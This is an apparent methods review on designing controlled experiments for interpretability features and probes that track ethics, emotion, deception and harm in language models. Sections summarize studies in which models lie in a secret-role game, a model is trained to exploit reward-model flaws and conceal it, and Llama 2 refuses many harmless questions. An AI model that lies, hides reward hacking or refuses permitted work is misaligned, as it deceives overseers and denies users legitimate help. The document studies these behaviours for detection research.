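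Random assignment does not guarantee that the writing model portrays every pairing equally well. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" resembled the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" and "guilty", with cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.34. When the researchers added it to the hidden states after a neutral greeting, the model apologized. The vector may include a reaction to anger. But Sofroniew and colleagues caution that the writing model may have portrayed expected pairings, such as an angry user and a sorry assistant, more convincingly than unexpected ones. The vector would then have picked up some of the apology from the dialogues. Either explanation would account for the model's apologies. In dialogues about wrongdoing, raters should check that a thief who shows no remorse is as believable as one who does.

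### The end of the user's turn and the start of the reply

Most of the texts in earlier sections end where the experimenter reads the activation. In a chat, the natural places to read it are the last punctuation mark of the user's message and the last token before the reply, which in this study was the colon after "Assistant".

Sofroniew and colleagues compared the values of emotion vectors at the user's punctuation and at the colon, using eight messages for which the user's emotion and that of a suitable reply should differ. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Across the eight messages, the values at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight.

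The model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply. The average values over the reply correlated at 0.87 with the values at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's punctuation. The colon therefore carries information about the coming reply that the end of the user's message does not. However, eight messages is a small sample, and the three correlations probably don't come from the same set of values. If they did, 0.59 would be about the highest value mathematically possible given the other two.

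A feature that is active at the colon between a confession of theft and the model's reply may reflect concern or refusal in the coming reply. Activity at the end of the confession is better evidence of a response to the theft, though it could also partly reflect preparation for the reply. Reports should give the activity at each position separately.

Even within one turn, the emotion vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. In 16 texts that gave two people different emotions, a later mention of one person, such as "her", caused the later layers to represent that person's emotion again. If ethics features behave similarly, a feature for Nora's wrongdoing might be inactive during a sentence about the weather and active again at the next "she". An experimenter who measures the feature only at the final token could miss it.

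### A probe that did well on held-out dialogues

The researchers also looked for a probe that would track a speaker's emotion at every token, whether or not the speaker showed it. They trained one probe on five kinds of dialogue and tested it on the held-out 10%. With 15 emotions to choose from, chance accuracy is 6.7%.

| What the speaker does with the emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses it naturally | 71% |
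| Hides it | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

Despite these figures, the probe may not have found a representation of unexpressed emotion. When Sofroniew and colleagues ran it on a large collection of natural documents, the scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

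Held-out dialogues could not reveal this, because the same procedure produced them and they probably shared the quirks. An ethics feature that passes a carefully written speaker design should therefore also be tested on ordinary text. The SAE wasn't trained on the experimenter's dialogues, so the feature itself can't have overfitted to them. But the experimenter may have chosen it from thousands for its results on those dialogues, and this selection can favor a feature that responds to the same quirks.

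### Talking about deception and deceiving

People who are lying usually avoid mentioning lies. For example, a player in a game with secret roles can lie by saying "I am a Liberal", which is an ordinary sentence about politics. A feature that responds to discussions of deception is unlikely to activate on that sentence.

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players secretly belong to a Liberal or a Fascist team, and wrote a transcript of the first rounds. The model enters at the sixth round as the Fascist leader, when the other players demand to know its side. A rule forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon anyone who breaks it. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Models also lied in variants without political terms, such as one with teams of snails and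 slugs.

The researchers then examined features in public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature for "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing the activations of more than 100 features labeled as related to deception. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, whether they turned these features fully down or fully up. With the same method, turning down a feature labeled as related to bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

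The evidence is preliminary, as the researchers note. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, and they report no counts or activation values for the inactive features. The activation and steering tests also used different models, so they do not show that the same features are both inactive and ineffective when steered.

The game also needs an honest counterpart. "Secrecy in interactions" may respond to the secret roles, which are there whether or not the model lies. Crossing the model's role with its claim would test this:

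| Assigned role | Claims to be a Liberal | Claims to be the Fascist leader |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | truth | lie |
| Fascist leader | lie | truth |

A feature for secrecy as a topic should be equally active in all four cells. A feature for the word "Liberal" would be more active in one column than the other, and a feature for the villain's role would be more active in one row than the other. A feature that detects lies should be active only in the two cells with lies, a pattern that appears only in the interaction between rows and columns.

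A model playing a Liberal will rarely claim to lead the Fascists, so the experimenter has to insert that reply. The model then reads a lie that it did not decide to tell. Inserting the replies in all four cells keeps the comparison fair, but the experiment then tests for false claims in the model's turn rather than the model's own decision to deceive.

A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues shows how a model's choices can introduce differences in subject matter between the groups being compared. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and sorted its replies by whether it made the trade, found the trade without executing it, or did neither. Activations of many SAE features together appeared to separate the replies that made the trade from those that did neither. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading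 transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". Unlike a refusal, a reply that executes a trade has to specify an order, so these features could separate the groups even if the model had no representation of dishonesty.

SAE features can carry information about lies even when a few labeled features do not activate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares probes trained on the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on its SAE features at one layer. The SAE probes detected lies about as well on most datasets, though usually slightly worse. A probe can combine thousands of features, including features for topics and writing style, so the result doesn't show that any single feature detects lies. The labeled features may stay inactive because their labels are wrong, or because the information is spread over many features.

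### Concealment and confession

Pairs of replies in which a model hides something in one and admits it in the other seem to offer a more direct comparison. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this. Other researchers later reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B and released their training data, which include 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it.

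One independent analysis compared the two kinds of reply at layer 50, using a public dictionary of 65,536 features. It averaged the hidden states over each reply, computed feature activations from that average, and tested every feature for a difference. To account for the number of tests, it counted a feature only if its p-value was below $0.05/65{,}536 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Forty-three features met this threshold and were more active on the concealing replies.

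A confession differs from a concealment in subject as well as in honesty. A confession has to mention the reward model and what the model does to get high scores from it, while a concealing reply is about something else. Two of the reported features suggest what concealing replies contain instead. One was often active on phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and the other on openings such as "That's an excellent question", but an assistant with nothing to conceal also uses both.

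The original Llama model never had the hidden objective, so it serves as a check. On the same replies, the feature for praise still showed a difference of 0.020 in this model, half the 0.040 in the trained model. Another feature, which did not meet the threshold, showed a larger difference in the original model (0.028) than in the trained one (0.017). At least part of the effect must therefore come from the wording. But a third feature showed a difference of 0.017 in the trained model and almost none in the original, which makes it a more interesting candidate.

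The effect disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of replies. The prompt comes before the reply and is the same in both versions, so its hidden states are also the same, and including them can only dilute the difference. The result therefore doesn't show that concealment is represented only in the reply. The published code also compares the two sets of replies as independent groups, which treats differences between prompts as noise. A test on the difference within each pair would remove much of that noise.

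The replies being compared need to match in subject. "I have no hidden objective" is true of the original model and false of the trained one, so the same words can be honest in one and deceptive in the other. Training also changes a model in other ways, so the comparison should include a third model that has similar training on reward models but acquires nothing to conceal. If a feature is active on the denial only in the model with the hidden objective, it would be much harder to explain by wording or topic.

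Models may also represent concealment separately from what is concealed. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion and displays another, such as someone who is desperate about a missed promotion but discusses it calmly. The dialogues covered all 210 ordered pairs of 15 emotions, with 100 dialogues per pair. The vectors for hidden emotions had very low cosines with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions. The vector for hidden anger was active when people said things like "I am not angry", and adding such vectors made characters deny the emotion. The researchers concluded that the vectors represent deflecting an emotion, not privately having it. A feature found by comparing concealment with confession might also respond to evasive talk, regardless of who is speaking.

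### When the instruction is the confound

The simplest way to get a model to lie is to ask it to. A common method is to give the model an honest or a dishonest role in the system prompt, the opening instructions of a chat, and train a probe to tell the resulting hidden states apart. The label "dishonest" then describes the instruction, and it describes the reply only if the model actually lies.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, used a version in which the system prompt asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers insert the same statement as the reply in both conditions. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe reads, for example, "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false.

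The researchers trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes detected deception on other datasets, while the set of facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of prompt pair explained 71.0%.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive. This has some support, since probes from seven pairs of control prompts, on behaviors such as joking and role-play, gave scores that clustered apart from those of the deception probes. But the results would be the same if the probes detected a deceptive role or theme in the instructions. The inserted statement doesn't show what the model would have chosen to say, and two of their own observations suggest that theme matters. The standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also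 flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX that the model gave while playing a company spokesperson with orders to protect Boeing's reputation, a situation that called for deception.

Jayabahu calculates how far the two labels overlap. Suppose each test question appears once with an honest and once with a deceptive instruction, and let $d$ be the fraction of replies that are lies under each instruction. The labels "deceptive instruction" and "lie" then agree in the following fraction of cases:

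$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\Big]$$

In the game with the secret bit, Gemma 2 9B never lied to rivals under the honest instruction and always lied under the deceptive one. The labels for instruction and lying agreed in every case, so they were perfectly aliased. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, which gives an agreement of $\frac{1}{2}(0.882+0.688)=0.785$. The labels differ in the remaining 21.5% of cases, which can help to distinguish them. An experimenter needs about 116 cases to get 25 in which the labels differ. That number rises to 500 at an agreement of 0.95, and no number is enough at an agreement of 1, so a model that follows instructions perfectly is the worst subject for this test.

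Jayabahu also inserted replies that did not state the bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions on new games with new wordings, scoring from 0.66 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). Five other tests used the model's own replies under the deceptive instruction to check whether the probes could separate obedient lies from disobedient truths. Only two had at least 25 replies of each kind. The probes scored 0.607 in one and 0.080 in the other, so they did not track lying consistently.

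Incentives can produce lies without any instruction to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. In the instructed set, system prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive, and those instructions determined the labels. In the spontaneous set, the prompts only gave it a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each reply was honest, made something up or left something out. On 120 replies, the judge agreed with a human on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

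For each set, Luikham computed the direction from honest to deceptive replies. Across the reply tokens, the cosine similarity between the two sets' directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. At that point, the main difference within the instructed set is the instruction itself.

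Probes transferred better in one direction than in the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive replies, so 0.5 is chance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed (last token of the prompt) | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

Overlapping labels could explain this pattern. In the instructed set, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction, the lie or both. The spontaneous set contains no instruction, so a probe trained on it has to use something in the replies, which also works when an instruction is present. Luikham makes two related suggestions, that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces and that the judge's noisier labels made the probe less likely to rely on details of the setting.

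The score of 0.89 shows that the probes trained on instructed deception had learned more than the instruction. They did much worse when classifying the type of deception as well. They correctly classified 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions, but 99.5% of the honest replies, so they often misclassified spontaneous deception as honesty.

An instruction such as "You are a dishonest assistant" introduces a cue word, a villain's role and a request for dishonest replies at once. If an ethics feature is active under this instruction, researchers should also test it on honest replies under the same instruction and on lies the model tells without it. A feature that responds only to the instruction will be active on the honest replies and inactive on the lies told without it.

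## Varying stance and genre

The texts about Nora express their stance through an adjective at the end, but a writer can also condemn or endorse an act in other ways. The method determines which tokens the experimenter can compare. The description of the act should always stay the same word for word. Otherwise the condemning version will tend to contain "stole" and the endorsing version "borrowed", and the description will change along with the stance.

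### Three ways to change the stance

Each row of the table changes the stance by a different method. The slashes separate the condemning, endorsing and neutral versions.

| Method | Text | Identical tokens that the stance can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Added verdict | Nora took the charity's money without permission. That was shameful / splendid / yesterday. The meeting ended at nine. | The full stop after the verdict and the closing sentence |
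| Embedding verb | The newsletter condemned / praised / described Nora's decision to take the charity's money without permission. | Everything after the verb |
| Prior context | People who take from charities disgust / delight / interest me. Nora took the charity's money without permission. | "me" and the whole sentence about Nora |

A verdict added after the sentence about the theft can't affect that sentence's hidden states, so any difference there points to an error in the code. The experimenter has to compare later tokens. The full stop after the verdict is the same token each time, but its hidden state probably contains a lot of information about the word before it. That influence should be weaker by the end of the closing sentence, but by then the text has moved on to the meeting, and an ethics feature may be inactive for that reason alone.

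An embedding verb comes before the act, so the experimenter can compare the feature's activation at "take", "money" and "permission" across versions. The verbs should have the same number of tokens so that the act stays in the same position. A detector of the word "condemned" should be active mainly at that word, so a difference at "permission" is better evidence of a response to stance. This difference isn't conclusive, because attention heads can copy information about the verb to later tokens.

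This method also attributes the stance to the newsletter. A reader might take "The newsletter praised Nora's decision" as a criticism of the newsletter, and a feature for the writer's own condemnation might not respond. The verbs differ in more than approval. "Denounced" suggests a public statement. "Accused" leaves open whether the theft happened, while "condemned", "praised" and "described" all treat Nora's decision as a fact.

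An opening sentence can express the writer's stance without changing the sentence about the theft, but the model has to apply the general remark in that opening to Nora. If the activation doesn't change, either the feature ignores stance or the model did not make the connection. In a separate run, the experimenter can ask the model whether the writer approves of what Nora did, and keep only the scenarios where it answers correctly. The opening also contains an emotional word, which may affect everything that follows. Placing the same opening before a sentence about watering a garden measures this effect.

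The neutral version helps to separate readings that the other two versions confuse. The table contains invented activations at "permission" for the embedding verb.

| Feature responds to | Condemned | Praised | Described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Any expressed opinion | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Expressed condemnation | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongdoing that nobody defends | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Without the last column, a feature for opinions looks like a topic detector, and a feature for undefended wrongdoing looks like a condemnation detector. Each version also needs an innocent counterpart about Nora's deposit, as in the act-by-stance design. The endorsing versions will sound odd because people rarely praise theft. A later section covers that problem.

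Nobody appears to have published a test of this kind on SAE features in 2025 or 2026. The controlled study by Liga and colleagues varies the norm and the cue word, but not stance or genre. The closest precedents come from content moderation research on whether a classifier reacts to harmful words or to how the writer uses them.

### Use and mention in counterspeech

A social media post that calls a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" uses the phrase, while a reply that quotes the phrase to call it inaccurate only mentions it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. Experts wrote the replies to hateful statements, and social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation.

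The researchers ran several classifiers on both the statement and the reply in each pair. A classifier that detects only the topic would flag both equally often.

| Classifier | Task | Statements flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | Hate speech | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | Hate speech | 63% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Hate speech | 80% | 9% |
| RoBERTa fake news | Misinformation | 95% | 98% |
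| GPT-4 | Misinformation | 92% | 10% |

ToxiGen HateBERT and RoBERTa fake news behaved almost exactly like topic detectors. GPT-4 did much better but still flagged about one reply in ten. The hate speech figures have margins of error of up to ten percentage points.

When Gligorić and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language, it mistook 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation for use. It flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread and 4.5% of the others. It also flagged 12.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people, compared with 0.8% of those that defended migrants. Among replies to misinformation, it flagged 25.0% of those with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without. It was less likely to flag replies containing blunt words such as "lies" or "fake". A prompt that explained the distinction, gave examples and asked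 for step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of flagged replies to 1.6% for hate and 4.2% for misinformation, but GPT-4 then caught about 2.4 percentage points fewer of the harmful statements on each task.

These pairs are less suitable for testing a feature. The longest word sequence shared by a statement and its reply averages only 3.4 words, and replies differ from statements in length, argument and addressee. A hateful statement is also itself a wrongful act, whereas the reply only reports one, so a feature that is active on the statement and inactive on the reply could be tracking either wrongful speech or the writer's stance. In the texts about Nora, by contrast, the theft takes place whether the writer condemns or praises it.

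*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an older set of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers, matches its texts more closely because each non-hateful sentence is a minimal edit of a hateful one. Five annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed that sentence and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

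One test set for hate speech classifiers includes 173 sentences that quote a hateful sentence in order to denounce it, for instance by calling such statements "deeply hurtful". Google's Perspective and two classifiers based on the language model BERT got only 16% to 33% of them right. A fourth classifier, SiftNinja, got 80% right, but mainly because it flagged so little, catching only 8% of the sentences that openly express hatred of a group. Likewise, finding that a feature is inactive on condemning quotations proves little unless the feature is active on the unquoted originals.

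In these denouncements the verdict usually follows the quotation, so activations on the quoted words cannot depend on it. Putting the verdict first, as in "It is hurtful to say that …", makes the quoted tokens comparable with those in "It is correct to say that …".

Newer models still make such errors. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open models on separate criteria. One criterion covered offensive wording and explicitly exempted mild, joking or quoted uses, but the models often flagged these anyway. Another was whether the author intended harm. GPT-5.2 identified 33% of the online comments that met this criterion, and Gemini identified 25%. The labels came from scores assigned by GPT-4.1, so some of these errors may be disagreements between models.

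Their scoring method could also help to check stance rewrites. GPT-4.1 rated each text from 0 to 10 on six scales, including how far it concerns a harmful theme ($h$), how far it approves of the act described ($a$) and how neutral or distanced the author is ($n$). A text counted as harmful in intention only if

$$h > 3, \qquad a > 3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a - n > 2$$

A text that recommends theft might score $h=8$, $a=7$ and $n=1$ and meet all three conditions, while a report of the same theft might score $h=8$, $a=1$ and $n=9$ and fail the last two. In a good set of stance rewrites, $h$ should stay the same while $a$ and $n$ change.

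Reclaimed slurs are another case where one word can express opposite stances. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine moderation systems and language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labeled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use.

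When the researchers told another system, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language is allowed, its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on reclaimed posts but also by 0.06 on derogatory ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts it recognized with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that were correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to a general drop in flagging rather than to an improved ability to distinguish the two kinds of post. The posts can't separate stance from speaker, because they are not rewrites of one another and whether a slur is reclaimed depends partly on who is speaking.

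### One act in three genres

Genre can vary in the same way as stance, with a fixed sentence inside different surroundings.

| Genre | Text | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| News report | Riverton, Tuesday. Nora took the charity's money without permission. | The theft appears to be real |
| Fictional scene | Chapter Two. Rain tapped on the window. Nora took the charity's money without permission. | Nobody real loses anything |
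| Request for help | Please help me write to the committee. Nora took the charity's money without permission. | The model has a task to carry out |

All three texts end in the same sentence, so the experimenter can compare that sentence token by token. However, the texts show only slight signs of their genres. A real news report would probably say that the police suspect Nora, and a novel would describe what she was thinking. Making the texts more natural would also make them differ more in wording, certainty and length.

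Including an innocent act in each genre helps to control for these side effects. Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on the theft and 2 on the deposit in news reports, and 6 and 0 in fiction. Fiction lowers both values by 2, but the difference between theft and deposit is 6 in both genres. The experimenter should also decide in advance whether a fictional theft counts as wrong, since it is wrong within the story but harms nobody outside it.

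"Fiction" covers both stories that a model reads or tells and roles that it plays, and the two can have very different effects. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then placed questions after various stories and conversations and computed a margin,

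$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one. A negative margin means that, overall, the non-factual answers score higher.

After a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin for questions on that subject barely changed. The change was somewhat larger after a story about a conscious language model with the tested model's name. After a conversation in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, the margin for questions about its consciousness became negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same. Another model had produced the assistant's side of this conversation, and the researchers replayed it. The stories and conversations were not matched in wording, so role-play may not be the only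 cause. Still, experiments that vary genre should keep storytelling separate from role-play.

Lampinen and colleagues also trained a probe, not an SAE feature, on ethical yes-or-no questions. It also reversed after the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. They suspected that such probes had learned which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual or ethical one, so they trained the factuality probe on opposite-day examples as well and used this version for the stories and conversations. They did not do the same for ethics, so the ethics result may reflect the expected answer rather than morality.

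Lampinen and colleagues also warn that the usual interpretation of SAE features assumes that a feature keeps the same meaning throughout a text. If an ethics feature responds differently after a role-play, the model's evaluation of the act may have changed, or the feature may no longer have the same meaning. Testing the theft and the deposit again within the role-play would show whether the feature still separates them.

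### Requests and preparation to refuse

A chat model can comment on, summarize or continue a news report, but a request gives it a particular task, which it may refuse. If a feature is more active on "Help me take the charity's money without permission" than on a report of the theft, the extra activation may reflect the coming refusal. The request also differs from the report in tense and grammatical person, and the theft it describes hasn't happened yet.

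In ordinary test sets, models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a harm feature and a refusal feature look the same. Separating them requires the middle rows of the table.

| Request | Reply | Harm feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | active | active |
| Harmful | Answer | active | inactive |
| Harmless | Refusal | inactive | active |
| Harmless | Answer | inactive | inactive |

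*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) supplies many examples for the third row. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful contrasts made with minimal edits. With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions about harmless settings, such as video games and sports, and partly refused the last one. In most of these cases, the model recognized the setting but still refused. It also fully refused 40% of requests for definitions and 32% of questions about historical events.

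Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% overall and to 4% for both definitions and historical events. Experimenters can therefore compare features on the same harmless questions, refused with the system prompt and answered without it. A feature that tracks refusal should change between the two conditions, while one that tracks content should not. The system prompt could also change a feature directly, which experimenters can check using questions that the model answers in both conditions.

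The emotion study compared the end of the user's message with the end of the prompt, and the same comparison helps separate harm from refusal. In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues collected plain requests of all four kinds in the table. They recorded hidden states at both positions, which are separated by the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At each position, they located the cluster of refused harmful requests and the cluster of answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the other two kinds were closer to.

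The hidden states at the end of the instruction grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless ones. The hidden states at the end of the prompt grouped by refusal. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1, similar to the low value that Reblitz-Richardson found for refusal and disapproval. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar division among SAE features, where harm features influence separate refusal features.

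Harmful and harmless requests usually differ in subject, so the grouping at the end of the instruction might still reflect topic. Harmless requests that models refused grouped with other harmless requests, even though Röttger and colleagues found that models tend to refuse such requests because of alarming vocabulary. This is some evidence that the grouping does not depend on words alone. But the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, which suggests that part of the harmfulness direction is specific to a subject.

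Zhao and colleagues also tested the two directions causally. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model output "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the hidden states changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the refusal direction doesn't alter the model's judgment of harm.

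The second half of this test is less convincing than the first. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a word of refusal, so the refusal direction might produce it regardless of the model's judgment. A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply make refusal words more likely.

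To test an ethics feature this way, the experimenter should put all four kinds of request in the same format. In this study, the requests grouped by harmfulness at only one of the tokens near the end of the instruction, its last token. A measurement taken even slightly later could therefore miss the grouping.

### Dilemmas, role-play and trolley problems

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activity across several types of moral prompt. The researchers examined individual neurons rather than SAE features, using a platform from the research organization Transluce that lists strongly active neurons with automatically generated descriptions. They counted a neuron as ethics-labeled if its description contained a word such as "moral", "harm" or "justice", but excluded 88 neurons as false matches.

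The 54 prompts came in four sets. For each set, the table lists the average share of ethics-labeled neurons and the median rank of the first such neuron, where rank 1 is the most active. The platform measures activity relative to each neuron's own extreme values.

| Prompts | Number | Ethics-labeled | Median first rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, policy and questions about ethics | 17 | 5.1% | 9 |
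| Role-play in a professional role | 6 | 5.7% | 9 |
| Trolley problem, varying how to divert the trolley | 15 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Trolley problem, varying who is on the tracks | 16 | 5.3% | 3 |

The similar shares are hard to interpret because the study has no non-moral prompts. A cake recipe might also give about 5%, if roughly that share of the model's neurons have such descriptions. The difference in rank is more interesting, but it depends heavily on one neuron, described as responding to ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and saving people. This neuron was among the ten most active in all 31 trolley prompts. When Dasdan and colleagues stopped counting it as ethics-labeled, the median ranks for the trolley sets moved from 3 to 6 and 7. The share of ethics-labeled neurons in the top ten fell from about 20% to about 10%, the same as in the other two sets.

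Even the original difference can't be attributed to genre, because the sets differ in other ways. The role-play prompts name ethical theories and offer three to five labeled options, while the trolley prompts offer two. The role-play prompts also cover different subjects, mixing dilemmas with questions about taxes and healthcare. For two trolley problems in the role-play set, the first ethics-labeled neurons were at ranks 3 and 4, like those in the trolley sets, whereas the healthcare question's was at rank 43. This suggests that subject matters more than prompt type.

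The rank of the first ethics-labeled neuron also varied widely within the role-play set, from 2 for cannibalism on a stranded spaceship to 37 for implanting false memories in a dying child. Explicit moral vocabulary does not explain the pattern either, since the first such neuron was at rank 78 when the model was asked to rank care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harm to particular people moves these neurons up the ranking, which would fit the trolley and cannibalism prompts.

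The measurements also combine the prompt with the model's reply. For each neuron, the platform reports the highest activity over the whole conversation without indicating which token produced it. An ethics-labeled neuron may rank highly because the model wrote about utilitarianism in its answer, even if the prompt barely activated it.

To isolate genre, an experimenter could take a dilemma such as whether a man should steal an overpriced drug for his dying wife. The experimenter would put the same core sentences in a news report, a short story, a role-play and a plain question, each ending with the same two answer options. A parallel set would replace the theft with an innocent purchase. The experimenter would then compare feature activity only on the shared sentences, before the model generates any text.

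## Varying the outcome and who suffers it

In most of the texts about Nora, the wrong act also causes harm. When she takes the charity's money, the charity has less to spend, so a feature for losses would pass many tests meant for a feature for wrongdoing. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models likewise gave higher ratings for wrongness and deserved punishment to the stories they rated as more harmful.

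Moral psychologists separate harm from wrongdoing with stories in which an action doesn't have the result the agent expects. Suppose Grace spoons powder into a coworker's coffee. In one version, she thinks the powder is poison, but it is sugar and the coworker is fine. In another, she thinks it is sugar because the container is labeled "sugar", but it is poison and the coworker dies. According to Young and Waytz (2013), people almost universally judge a failed poisoning morally worse than an accidental one, although only the accident hurts anyone.

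### Crossing belief with outcome

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, used all four combinations of what the agent believes and what happens.

| | The coworker dies | The coworker is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Grace believes the powder is poison | Intentional harm | Attempted harm |
| Grace believes the powder is sugar | Accidental harm | Neutral act |

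Adults give more weight to the agent's belief than to the outcome. Tsoi and Young (2018), in *Moral reasoning*, report that people often judge a failed attempt to be just as wrong as a successful one. The outcome affects how much punishment people think the agent deserves, but not how wrong they think the act was.

These findings give predictions for an ethics feature. The activations below are invented, and the effects are calculated with the formulas used for act and stance, replacing those factors with belief and outcome.

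| Feature responds to | Intentional | Attempted | Accidental | Neutral | Belief | Outcome | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurs | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Intention to harm | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongness | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Deserved punishment | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| False belief | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

The most useful comparison is between attempted and accidental harm. Writing $y$ for the activation, the difference between them equals the difference between the two main effects:

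$$y_{\text{attempted}} - y_{\text{accidental}} = \text{belief effect} - \text{outcome effect}$$

The predicted difference between the two cases is −8 for the harm detector and +8 for the intention and wrongness detectors. It is zero for a detector of false beliefs, because the agent has a false belief in both cases.

The design can't separate intention from wrongness, because their rows are identical. Separating them requires cases of intended harm that is permissible, such as a dentist giving an injection that will hurt, and of wrongdoing without an intention to harm, such as a driver who never checks the brakes. A feature for believing that something is harmful would also produce this row, even if it ignored what Grace does. A version in which she thinks the powder is poison but leaves it on the shelf would detect such a feature.

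The wrongness row also depends on the kind of wrong and on the experimenter's ethical view. Tsoi and Young report that innocent intentions excuse much less when the violation concerns purity, as when two people sleep together without knowing they are siblings. If the experimenter thinks an act is wrong only because of the harm it does, the wrongness detector should have the same values as the harm detector.

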